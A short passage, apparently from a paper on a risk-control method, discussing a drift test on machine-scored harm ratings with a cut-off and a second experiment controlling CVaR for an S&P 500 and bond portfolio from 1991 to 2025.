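The drift was also easy to handle. It made answers with high machine scores more common, and a cut-off blocks those answers. A developer could also have seen the drift in the machine scores, without any ratings. A harder test would add harmful answers with low machine scores, or change the raters' standards halfway through.

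In a second experiment, λ was the share of a portfolio in the S&P 500 index, with the rest in government bonds. From 1991 to 2025, the CVaR over the latest 180 days stayed close to its target, with modest rises around the dot-com crash and the 2008 financial crisis and after the pandemic. The method suits this problem better than it suits harm ratings because the loss can be calculated from market prices every day at no cost.
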